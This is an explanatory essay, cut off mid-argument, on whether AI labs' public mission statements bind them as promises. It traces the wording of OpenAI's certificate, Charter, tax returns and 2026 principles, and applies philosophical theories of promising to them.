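# Do AI labs' public mission statements bind them as promises to humanity?

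## What have AI labs told the public they are for?

Several of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, often called labs, have mission statements that name humanity as the beneficiary, which is unusual for a company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, describe themselves in similar terms.

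Whether a mission statement binds the company that publishes it depends a good deal on where it appears. The same words can differ greatly in force between a website and a certificate of incorporation. Most of the discussion below is about OpenAI, because it began as a charity and many rewordings of its mission are on record.

### The papers of 2015

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before its founders announced the project. A copy is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's attorney general, who oversees the state's charities. Article Third defines OpenAI's purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology "will benefit the public", OpenAI will seek to open-source it "when applicable", and the corporation "is not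 organized for the private gain of any person". Under Article Fifth, its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes, and no director, officer or private person may take a share of its income or assets. If OpenAI dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid goes to another charity or to a government for public use.

The 2015 certificate does not contain the words "safe", "humanity" or "AGI", but later writers have tended to read them into it. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, an essay in an online law magazine, describes the property as dedicated to "safe" AI research. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a company incorporated in 2015 with a mission about AGI, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". In its lawyers' letter to California's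 attorney general, OpenAI (2025) also credits the founders with the AGI mission.

OpenAI's public announcement of 11 December 2015 was warmer in tone. It gave the company's goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make a financial return. The 2017 registration form repeats this and adds that OpenAI "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way".

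OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020. The new purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff, legal scholars and nonprofit groups. The original bylaws had left such changes largely to the directors by making them the corporation's only members and giving members a vote on any amendment. However, the certificate provides for no members.

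### Four legal terms, and OpenAI's changes of form

A nonprofit corporation has no owners to receive its profits. It can charge for services, pay salaries and own businesses, but any surplus has to go back into its purpose. OpenAI, Inc. is a nonprofit exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and it files a public return every year.

A charitable trust, in the strict sense, is property that trustees are given for a charitable purpose and may not use for anything else. American states extend this idea to charitable corporations to differing degrees. The *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), from a coalition of California nonprofits, argues that every asset of a charity operating in the state is dedicated to charitable purposes. The petitioners are advocates, but they base this claim on California case law. OpenAI's "irrevocably dedicated" clause also supports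 the claim. The clause is standard wording that appears almost verbatim in California's model articles for charities.

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on behalf of another person or a stated purpose. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charity's purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI, states that the nonprofit's board owes duties to the nonprofit, the mission and "the public beneficiaries". Delaware's attorney general, who legally represents those beneficiaries, identifies them as "all of humanity".

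A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders whose certificate of incorporation must name a public benefit. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. By default, the law does not put the benefit first or dedicate the company's property to charity. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission", which sounds firmer than a duty to balance. OpenAI's PBC is subject to a stricter rule on safety and security, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained.

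OpenAI has used all of these forms except the free-standing trust. The dates below come from its own account, from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and from press reports:

- December 2015: OpenAI, Inc. begins as a Delaware nonprofit.
- 2019: The nonprofit creates a for-profit subsidiary under its control. This "capped-profit" company limits what investors can earn and leaves anything above the limit to the nonprofit.
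- December 2024: OpenAI proposes that a PBC run the business while the nonprofit turns to philanthropy. In May 2025 it changes course, and Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes its assurance that the nonprofit will keep control.
- 28 October 2025: The for-profit becomes OpenAI Group PBC, under a nonprofit with a new name, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. The profit cap ends.
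- June 2026: OpenAI files confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September it rules out a listing that year, as The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported.

Since October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its public benefit corporation (PBC) have had the same mission, by agreement. They also have nearly the same directors. All of the foundation's eleven board members joined the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and a second director is due to step down from the PBC's board within a year. Directors who serve on both boards therefore owe different duties in each role.

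### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, while it was still only a nonprofit. The Charter opens with OpenAI's mission and its definition of AGI. OpenAI then writes that it "will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", but will also consider the mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". So by its own account, OpenAI could succeed without building AGI. The Charter then introduces four principles with its key sentence, "To that end, we commit to the following principles".

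OpenAI commits, under "broadly distributed benefits", to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". In the same section it says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It also says it expects to need a great deal of money, and commits to minimising conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could hinder broad benefit.

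The "Long-term safety" section of OpenAI's Charter contains the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It plans to work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI does not specify who would estimate those odds or decide whether a rival counts as value-aligned.

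OpenAI says under "technical leadership" that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. This is in slight tension with its promise to stop competing, though the two are consistent as long as no rival meets the condition for that promise. Under the last principle, "cooperative orientation", OpenAI commits to providing public goods. In 2018 this meant publishing most of its research, but OpenAI warned in the same paragraph that it expected to publish less over time.

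### The tax returns and the word "safely"

Charities with OpenAI's tax status file Form 990, a tax return on which they briefly describe their mission. An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 and compared them line by line. Willison notes that these descriptions have some legal weight, since the tax authority can use them to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission.

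| Tax year | Aim in the mission text | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", and share plans openly | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | As before, without the line on sharing plans | As before | Yes |
| 2020 | As before, but "humanity" without "as a whole" | As before | Yes |
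| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI "that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity" | "Safely", plus the 2021 wording | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | None | No |

The tax returns support Willison's account. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 includes "safe AI technology" but not "safely". The 2021 text reproduced by Intellispect, a site that republishes nonprofit filings, also lacks "safely". The word appears in OpenAI's returns for 2022 and 2023, but the 2024 return states the mission in a single sentence that omits it.

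The common press claim that "safely" appeared in all of OpenAI's earlier tax filings is wrong. Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the word "was found in every IRS filing previously", but her own year-by-year list shows it in two years out of eight. The list also has six wordings, which makes five changes rather than six. Every return before 2024 did include some reference to safe AI, the aim of having the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and the phrase about financial return. The phrase about financial return is arguably the bigger loss, and the headlines mostly left it out.

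Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, was the first to notice the 2024 change. In The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, he interprets the removal of the wording about safety and financial return as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. The timing gives some support to this reading, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed that return on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the restructuring. But the short sentence had already been in the Charter since 2018 and in the amended certificate since 2020. OpenAI also still writes of AI "that safely benefits humanity" in the same return's account of the year's activities. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words and approach "changed to serve the same goal".

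OpenAI also made a smaller, less noticed edit outside the mission text. In its 2022 tax return, it stated that each of its related companies was "legally bound to pursue the Organization's mission", and explained this as "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", free of profit incentives. The 2023 return keeps the statement that the companies are legally bound to pursue the mission but omits the explanation.

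In 2023 OpenAI gave investors another version of its mission. Its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for an investment vehicle, opens with a notice that the mission is "ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". According to the notice, the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". That year, the investors' contract therefore referred to "safe" AGI, the tax return used "safely benefits", and the Charter's mission sentence had neither wording.

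### What the other labs have published

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021, and its certificate has to name the benefit it will promote. Willison (2026) quotes copies that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware. In 2021 the benefit was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 replaces that aim with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has never been a charity and doesn't file a yearly mission statement with the tax authority, so there is less public record of how its wording has changed.

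Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. xAI, which Elon Musk founded after leaving OpenAI's board, launched in July 2023 with the goal of understanding the true nature of the universe, a goal that includes no beneficiary. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary corporations, and for them these statements are public communication with no special place in the company's legal purpose.

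### Four kinds of sentence

The texts above contain four kinds of sentence, though people call them all "the mission," and an argument that works for one kind may fail for another.

Some of the labs' statements are worded as descriptions of an organisation's aim, without committing anyone to do anything. Examples are "OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and Google DeepMind's mission statement. Anthropic's purpose clause is also of this kind, although its place in the company's certificate of incorporation gives the directors a legal duty to weigh it.

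A statement of intention describes what the speaker plans to do. Two examples from OpenAI are "We will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI" and its 2015 line about seeking to open-source technology "when applicable".

A speaker makes an explicit commitment by stating the obligation outright, as in "we commit to stop competing". Five sentences in OpenAI's Charter use "commit" or "committed" in this way, but the mission sentence is not one of them. OpenAI commits to principles for reaching the mission's outcome, which is much less than guaranteeing that outcome.

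Among the texts here, only OpenAI's certificate contains a legal dedication of assets. Unlike the other kinds of statement, a dedication changes what the holder may do with the property, regardless of what anyone later intends.

A few lines are hard to classify. OpenAI's "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" is worded as a report of an existing legal duty. That was roughly true of the nonprofit's directors when OpenAI published it, but for the staff, or for investors in the later companies, the line could only have been a figure of speech or a pledge.

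### Did the 2026 principles replace the Charter?

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which restates its mission and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It doesn't mention the Charter or include a stop-and-assist clause. The closest it comes to one is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". It also replaces most of the Charter's language of commitment with statements of belief and intention, and the only sentence containing "committed" is about "doing our part to make the future better than the past".

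Euronews (2026) compared the two texts and called the new one "the 2026 version", as if it had replaced the Charter. OpenAI has encouraged that reading by describing its work as "guided by five core principles" in its June 2026 public policy agenda and linking to Altman's list (OpenAI, 2026).

The Charter still formally stands, though, and was on OpenAI's website in August 2026. In an October 2025 agreement with California, which neither side can end alone, OpenAI committed to having the PBC publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Delaware's attorney general announced a matching condition. Replacing the Charter by blog post would have breached those terms, so the new principles are better read as a supplement to it. It is less clear how much legal protection the terms give the stop-and-assist clause, because the clause is missing from the PBC's certificate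 of incorporation, as Not For Private Gain points out.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI "will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". He did not explain how the five new principles relate to the four old ones.

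## Is a public declaration of purpose a promise?

People have many duties they never chose, such as the duty not to harm others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that the duty to keep a promise is different because the promisor takes it on voluntarily and owes it only to the promisee. So if OpenAI's mission is a promise, someone has a claim on OpenAI to carry it out, and grounds for complaint if it does not.

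### Predictions, intentions, promises and vows

People often promise things without using the word, so philosophers look for other signs. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, the philosopher Philip Pettit sorts statements by the excuses a speaker can still use after failing to act. Suppose someone says they will come to a party and then stays home. If they were only reporting their state of mind, as an observer might, they can say that they misread it or that they later changed their mind. If they were avowing an intention, which means making up their mind as they spoke, they can say they changed their mind but not that they misread it. If they promised, they can use neither excuse, though they can still plead ignorance, extreme pressure or an obstacle such as a broken leg. Speakers give up these excuses to make their words more credible.

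*Campaign Promises*, a 2019 master's thesis by Ryan Hanford, sets out the philosopher John Searle's conditions for promising. The speaker has to describe a future act of their own and intend the words to create an obligation, and the hearer has to prefer that the act happen. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation includes the line "The resulting technology will benefit the public". This line describes the technology, not OpenAI's conduct, so it reads as a prediction rather than a promise.

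A vow need not have a promisee. Thomas Aquinas treated vows as promises to God, but some recent accounts of vows and oaths involve no recipient. Kyle Fruh argues that oaths are voluntary obligations made to no one, and Alida Liberman treats both oaths and vows as resolutions that allow no exceptions. If OpenAI's mission were a vow, OpenAI could betray it without wronging anyone in particular, and nobody could release OpenAI from it. This reading avoids having to explain how a company could promise something to eight billion people. However, it fits badly with the Charter, in which OpenAI describes its "primary fiduciary duty" as owed to humanity.

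By Pettit's test, OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a stronger statement than its 2026 principles. In the Charter, OpenAI "commits" and expects the document to guide it "throughout" AGI's development. In the principles, Altman writes of being "prepared to update our positions as we learn more" and can imagine trading some of users' empowerment for more resilience. This lets OpenAI excuse a departure by saying it changed its mind, so most of the 2026 principles are avowals. The contrast is imperfect because OpenAI also introduced the Charter as a "strategy", and people expect companies to revise strategies.

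### What the main theories require

Three of OpenAI's sentences make good test cases. The mission sentence is "OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The influence commitment, in the Charter, is "to use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all. Under the dedication clause in the 2015 certificate, OpenAI's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes.

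**Normative power.** David Hume found it mysterious that people could create obligations just by speaking, and compared promising to transubstantiation. Normative power theorists accept that people have this ability and explain it by the interests it serves. Joseph Raz thinks the main interest is in being able to commit oneself to others, which makes cooperation easier. David Owens thinks people often want authority over what someone else does, for its own sake. For example, a person whose friend has promised them a lift home has the right to require it.

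Seana Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, bases the power to promise on what good relationships between equals need. She imagines two people who plan to move to a particular city together, where the plan matters far more to one than to the other. If the less keen person can only state an intention, the other has to hope that the intention doesn't change, and may start to bargain or plead. A promise ends this by giving the other person the power to decide. Shiffrin mostly has friends and families in mind, but the public is in a similar position with an AI lab. People have a great deal at stake in how the lab uses AGI, and without a promise they can only hope that it doesn't change its mind.

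On a normative power theory, a speaker must communicate an intention to take on an obligation in order to promise. Shiffrin adds that the promisee needs an easy way to refuse. The influence commitment meets the main requirement, since committing to something is taking on an obligation. The mission sentence doesn't, because OpenAI only describes an aim in it. In the dedication clause, OpenAI uses a normative power over property rather than the power to promise, giving up the right to spend its assets on other ends. The word "irrevocably" also distinguishes the clause from an ordinary promise, because a promisee can release the promisor from an ordinary promise.

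Raz adds that a promise gives the promisor a reason to disregard most of the considerations against keeping it. If the influence commitment is a promise, OpenAI shouldn't weigh it against ordinary profit every time the two conflict, although a grave enough emergency could outweigh it. This standard is stricter than the balancing Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation's directors.

**Social convention.** Hume thought that promises make sense only within a human convention, which people first follow out of self-interest and later come to see as moral. John Rawls compared such practices to baseball, in which nobody can hit a home run without the rules of the game. He argued that anyone who voluntarily takes the benefits of a just institution has to follow its rules, so a person who breaks a promise free-rides on everyone who keeps theirs. The central rule of promising is that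 a person who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances must do X, unless they have an accepted excuse.

On a practice theory of promising such as Rawls's, words count as a promise only if an existing practice treats them as one. In ordinary English, "we commit" counts as a promise, while "our mission is" belongs to a looser practice of corporate self-description. OpenAI's dedication clause falls under a different institution, charity law, but Rawls's reasoning applies to it directly. OpenAI applied for tax exemption in September 2016 and received it that November. Because it accepted the benefits of being a charity, it is obliged to follow the rules for charities, whether or not it ever promised anything.

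Mark van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, repeats a common objection to convention theories of promising. If breaking a promise is wrong because it free-rides on the practice of promising, everyone who upholds the practice has an equal complaint, yet the person the promisor let down seems to have a special one. The objection is much weaker when applied to a pledge to all of humanity, since almost everyone who upholds the practice is also an intended beneficiary of the pledge.

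**Expectation and assurance.** T. M. Scanlon does without the convention. He starts from the wrong of leading people to count on something and then letting them down, and states the duty as Principle F. In it, A is the speaker, B is the hearer and X is the act. The principle has six conditions:

1. By a free and deliberate act, A makes B count on A's doing X, except if B agrees to let A off.
2. A knows that B wants assurance of this.
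3. A acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe that it has succeeded.
4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A intends B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions hold, A must do X unless B consents to A not doing it or A has a special justification. Van Roojen notes that the principle can apply even where nobody has made a promise, which will matter for people who relied on the labs' mission statements.

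The influence commitment can satisfy the conditions for some readers of the Charter. OpenAI wrote the Charter with feedback from "many people internal and external to OpenAI", so it presumably knew that some of them wanted assurance about who would gain from AGI (condition 2), and it probably meant the sentence to give them that assurance (condition 3). But conditions 4 to 6 require knowledge that both sides share, and most people have never read the Charter. On Scanlon's theory, then, OpenAI may have bound itself to a few thousand attentive readers rather than to humanity.

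The mission sentence does not clearly meet condition 1. A reasonable reader might expect OpenAI to aim at AGI that benefits everyone, but hardly to guarantee it, so X could at most be "pursue this mission". The dedication clause meets the condition more clearly, at least for state officials and any donors who knew about it, because they had an obvious interest in where the money could go.

Critics have long objected that theories like Scanlon's are circular. B's best reason to expect A to act is that A has a duty to, but A has no duty until B expects it. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace conclude that a social practice has to supply the initial expectation. Van Roojen replies that the expectation and the duty can arise together. Kolodny and Wallace have a point in OpenAI's case, because the company was less than three years old in April 2018 and readers had little reason to expect it to keep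 its commitments except that people who say "commit" usually mean it.

**Joint commitment.** Margaret Gilbert holds that promisor and promisee make a promise together. They jointly commit to a plan in which the promisor acts, and each must openly express readiness to commit, so that both know it. On this account, none of the three sentences is a promise to the general public, because OpenAI wrote them alone. Staff who joined because of the Charter may have expressed the required readiness, and so may officials who dealt with OpenAI as a charity.

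| Theory | Mission sentence | Influence commitment | Dedication clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative power | No: OpenAI describes an aim | Yes: OpenAI takes on an obligation | Binding, but as a limit on property |
| Social convention | Doubtful: few people treat "our mission is" as a pledge | Yes: "we commit" is a normal way to promise | Binding under the rules for charities |
| Assurance (Principle F) | At most a duty to pursue the mission | Yes, to readers who wanted the assurance | Yes, to officials and donors who knew of it |
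| Joint commitment | No: the public took no part | Not with the public, perhaps with staff | Perhaps with the state |

So the influence commitment has the best claim to be a promise and the mission sentence the weakest, but the mission sentence still affects what the promise requires. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind argue that a promise strengthens and protects a reason the promisor already had to act for the promisee's sake. They call the reason the promisor communicates the "point" of the promise, and it determines what the promisor must do. If two friends agree to have a drink and one promises to be outside the pub at eight, she doesn't keep her word by turning up and leaving at 8.01. In the Charter, OpenAI states its mission and then introduces its commitments with "To that end". The mission is therefore the point of the commitments, and OpenAI couldn't keep them by complying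 only technically, in ways that do nothing for the people AGI is supposed to benefit.

### The comparison with election promises

The closest case that philosophers have studied in detail is the election promise. Liberman, in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, treats at least some campaign pledges as real promises. Candidates usually think they are making promises, the press and public accuse them of breaking their promises, and the website PolitiFact keeps count. She suggests two ways voters could accept a candidate's promise. The candidate might make an offer to the electorate as a whole, which accepts by electing them. Or the candidate might make an offer to each citizen, who accepts by voting for them, and the promise takes effect if the candidate wins. In both cases, voters who change their minds can release the politician from the promise by organising a recall or declining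 to re-elect them.

The public doesn't elect the people who run AI labs. It never voted for OpenAI's Charter, and subscribing to ChatGPT is not a vote for it. The public also can't recall OpenAI's board. On theories that require a promise to be accepted, a lab's pledge is therefore weaker than a politician's.

A campaign pledge can be understood as a promise even if it contains no promising words. Hanford's example is George H. W. Bush's 1988 line, "Read my lips: no new taxes". Bush didn't say "promise" or "commit", but voters treated it as a broken promise when he signed tax increases into law. So the wording of the mission sentence doesn't settle whether it is a promise. The bigger difference is that Bush named something he could do or refuse to do, whereas the mission sentence names an outcome for the whole world.

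Hanford also argues that campaign promises break Searle's rule that the hearer must want the promised act. A candidate speaks to opponents as well as supporters, and to opponents the pledge is more like a threat. OpenAI's statement that it "will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI" is likewise more like a threat to someone who wants nobody to build AGI. The influence commitment mostly avoids this problem, because even people who oppose AGI would presumably rather have it serve everyone than a few.

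### Promising when you might give in

Liberman holds that it is wrong to make a promise unless the promised act is morally permissible, the promise is not deceptive, the promisor makes it in good faith, and the promisor is realistic about their own abilities. Someone who is unsure they will keep a promise can still meet all four conditions, depending on why they are unsure.

Liberman gives the example of a farmer who promises his farm to his daughter. If he might fail because the government could seize the land for a highway, his doubt is external. He can be fully committed, and he deceives nobody as long as his daughter knows about the risk. If he might fail because his friends jeer at the idea of a woman running a farm and he tends to give in to them, his doubt is internal. Either he isn't really committed, which is bad faith, or he is committed to something he expects to abandon, which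 is unrealistic. Liberman thinks many campaign promises fail in this second way, because politicians can foresee the pull of donors and re-election. The acceptable level of doubt is lower when the stakes are high or the promise is solemn and public.

A lab that doubts it can resist competition may have both kinds of doubt. Whether AGI benefits everyone depends partly on rivals and governments, so doubt about the mission is largely external. Altman wrote in 2026, "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone." Liberman would allow a promise in those conditions if the audience understood the uncertainty, but the word "ensure" conveys little of that uncertainty.

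The stop-and-assist clause is different because a rival can't prevent OpenAI from stopping, though it can make OpenAI lose a great deal by doing so. If OpenAI's leaders doubted in 2018 that they would accept that loss, their doubt was internal, and by Liberman's argument they shouldn't have made the commitment. Even if they were sincerely confident, the commitment might still not have been acceptable, because Liberman notes that most people overrate themselves and holds that promisors with this much at stake should correct for it.

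A lab might defend breaking its word by saying that the pressure was too great, which Pettit accepts as an excuse when keeping one's word would have been heroic. But OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared a race, so it could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the pressure of one. A lab might also say that it had come to believe stopping would be a mistake. Liberman distinguishes a reasonable change of belief from giving in to temptation, and this defence could succeed if, say, helping the leading project turned out to be dangerous. It would be less convincing if the new belief coincided with a large commercial opportunity.

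The lab might also point out that its promise was conditional, applying only to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". Liberman borrows the philosopher Berislav Marušić's reply that a promise involves little commitment if its conditions exclude every serious temptation, and that the original doubt remains if they don't. OpenAI's conditions are open to the first complaint, because a lab that didn't want to stop could decide that no rival was sufficiently value-aligned.

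Liberman advises people who doubt their own resolve to make it harder to give in. While campaigning to be Los Angeles city attorney, Carmen Trutanich promised not to seek higher office during his term, and to buy a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "I AM A LIAR" if he did. He ran for district attorney in 2012 and never bought the advertisement. Liberman suggests he should have paid the newspaper in advance. OpenAI's profit cap worked in roughly this way by limiting how much investors could gain from a race, but OpenAI removed the cap in 2025.

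None of this would cancel the commitment. Liberman's conditions concern whether someone should make a promise, and she presumes that a promise can bind even if it was wrong to make. She also concedes that politicians may do best to make such promises anyway, since voters can then hold them to something. That seems right for labs too, since critics would have much less to hold OpenAI to if it had never written the Charter.

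### Founders, companies and successors

Pettit, drawing on work with Christian List, argues that a company itself can make promises, not only its founders or directors. It has no voice of its own, but it speaks through people whom its rules authorise, and its members commit themselves to living up to what those people say. If the proper officers agree to repay a loan, unhappy shareholders can't later claim that the officers got the company's intention wrong, because the officers formed that intention by agreeing.

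Pettit also argues that this mind is more than a sum of the members' opinions, because majority votes can produce contradictions. Suppose that three directors have to decide whether a rival triggers the stop-and-assist clause, which requires the rival to be both safety-conscious and close to AGI:

| | Safety-conscious? | Close to AGI? | Clause triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
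| Director B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion. The board has to resolve this, and may end up with a view that most of its members don't hold. That is why Pettit treats companies as agents that can make promises and answer for them. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, start from the duties of individuals, including promise-keeping, and ask how each duty would apply to a group.

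On this account, OpenAI's statements bind OpenAI, not its founders as private individuals. Jonathan Levy signed the 2015 certificate as incorporator, but nobody supposes that he personally owes humanity anything for doing so. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whom the 2017 registration form lists as directors, had a duty to help OpenAI keep its word while they served. A pledge that a founder made in his own name could bind him personally.

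The original promisor still exists after the restructuring, because the nonprofit that published the Charter is now the OpenAI Foundation. It is harder to say whether the Charter binds OpenAI Group PBC, which descends from a subsidiary created a year after the Charter.

One reason to think that the PBC is bound as well is its continuity with the earlier for-profit. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI described the plan as a "transition" of the existing for-profit, which would operate "subject to the same mission as the nonprofit". OpenAI also wrote, in describing the new structure, that the mission "continues to guide everything we do" (it has used "we" in this way through every change of form). If much the same directors pursue the same purposes and speak in the same name, then by Pettit's criteria the PBC is largely the same agent in a new legal form. It also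 keeps the reputation that the earlier commitments earned. A buyer that took OpenAI's models and computers but not its name, board or mission would be a new agent that had not made those promises.

The other reason is that OpenAI made new commitments in October 2025. Under its agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend the article that states its mission. Delaware's attorney general was pleased that OpenAI had "committed" to governance that "requires primacy for safety and security" and to using the corporation's resources to benefit the public (Delaware News, 2025). Even Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the restructuring, lists the Charter, including its stop-and-assist commitment, as surviving it. The October commitments come closer to satisfying Gilbert's theory than anything OpenAI published alone,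 because officials negotiated and openly agreed to them.

The nonprofit could still lose the means to keep its promises. It appoints the PBC's directors but doesn't run the business directly. If it lost control of the PBC, it might say that it could no longer steer AGI's deployment. That would be a poor excuse if the nonprofit had given control away, since Pettit and Liberman hold agents responsible for obstacles they create themselves.

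### The objection that it is only marketing

Many people will think this takes mission statements too seriously, because companies say uplifting things about themselves all the time and everyone knows it is marketing. The legal version of this objection is the doctrine of puffery, which has its own tests. The moral version could mean either that OpenAI never presented its words as a serious commitment, or that nobody believed it would follow through.

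Shiffrin argues that a promise binds even if the person receiving it doesn't believe it will be kept. In an example she takes from Scanlon, a friend who has failed to repay earlier loans sincerely promises to repay a new one, and the lender hands over the money without expecting it back. Scanlon thinks the borrower should repay for some other reason, such as gratitude, because the promise created no expectation. Shiffrin replies that the borrower owes the money because he promised. Otherwise, people with bad reputations would be free to break their promises, and could never redeem themselves by making a binding one. Her view is more plausible, especially for companies, since otherwise a company could reduce what it owes the public by repeatedly misleading it.

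The objection that the words were never a serious commitment is stronger, at least against the mission sentence. Shiffrin herself requires the promisee to take the promise as sincere, not as a joke. Liberman accepts that campaign pledges might stop counting as promises in an extremely cynical country, and the public may already be that cynical about mission statements. But the objection doesn't work against everything OpenAI has published. OpenAI has also said it would stop competing with a rival and help it, which few companies say in their marketing. The dedication clause isn't marketing, and ProMarket's introduction to an interview with Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, describes a nonprofit's purpose as "a binding commitment made to the public".

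OpenAI has also asked people to take its mission seriously. To defend its plans in the 2025 letter, it presented a decade of changes to California's attorney general as "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". Daniel Friedrich and Nicholas Southwood treat promises as invitations to trust. On that view, a speaker who invites trust and benefits from it can't later plead that nobody should have trusted them. But this argument applies only to the aims and stated commitments that OpenAI invited people to trust, since it never guaranteed that AGI would turn out well.

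A company can avoid the problem by saying plainly that it might change its mind, as Altman did about the 2026 principles. That warning applies only to those principles and can't undo the commitments of 2018, because a promisor can't release itself from a promise.

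## Can humanity be owed a promise, and who could release a lab from it?

A promisee can hold the promisor to a promise or release him from it. Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, states the usual view that only the promisee can release him.

Humanity has no obvious way to accept a promise or release a lab from one. It holds no meetings or votes and has no spokesman. Around a quarter of living people are children, and many of the people who will live with AGI have not been born. Yet Sam Altman said in a 2017 interview that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole" (quoted in Latsonas, *The Punctilio of Humanity*, 2026).

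### Does humanity have to accept the promise?

Roth (2016), in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, argues that a promise should not bind anyone until the promisee accepts it, because people don't always want what others promise them. The promisee also has to decide whether to release the promisor, and she may not want that responsibility. She may like what the promisor is doing but dislike the idea that he is doing it for her. Many people probably feel this way about AI labs. They want AI to be safe, but they never asked OpenAI to build it on their behalf.

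For Roth, accepting a promise means intending that the promisor do what he promised, and telling him so. Expecting him to do it is not enough. Someone who overhears a promise to another person may feel sure that the promisor will keep it, but she can't accept it or release him from it. OpenAI addresses its Charter to the public, so its readers aren't just overhearing a promise to someone else. But few of them have responded, so by Roth's test hardly anyone has accepted.

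Shiffrin thinks this requirement is too strict. In her view, it is enough that the promisee has an easy way to reject the promise or waive performance. She points to the commitment parents make to a newborn, which the baby can't understand and which still holds through the child's tantrums and adolescence. If she is right, a lab can make a promise to people who are too young to know about it.

Roth replies that a person may think a promise too inappropriate to deserve an answer, or may receive so many that she can't keep track of which to reject, just as people struggle to keep up with e-mail. This is a fair worry about companies, since nobody can write to every firm that says it is working for her. But Shiffrin doubts that a stranger's refusal must always reach the promisor. She discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of someone who promises in a newspaper advertisement to be in bed by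 nine every night. A reader can presumably reject that promise by shrugging and turning the page.

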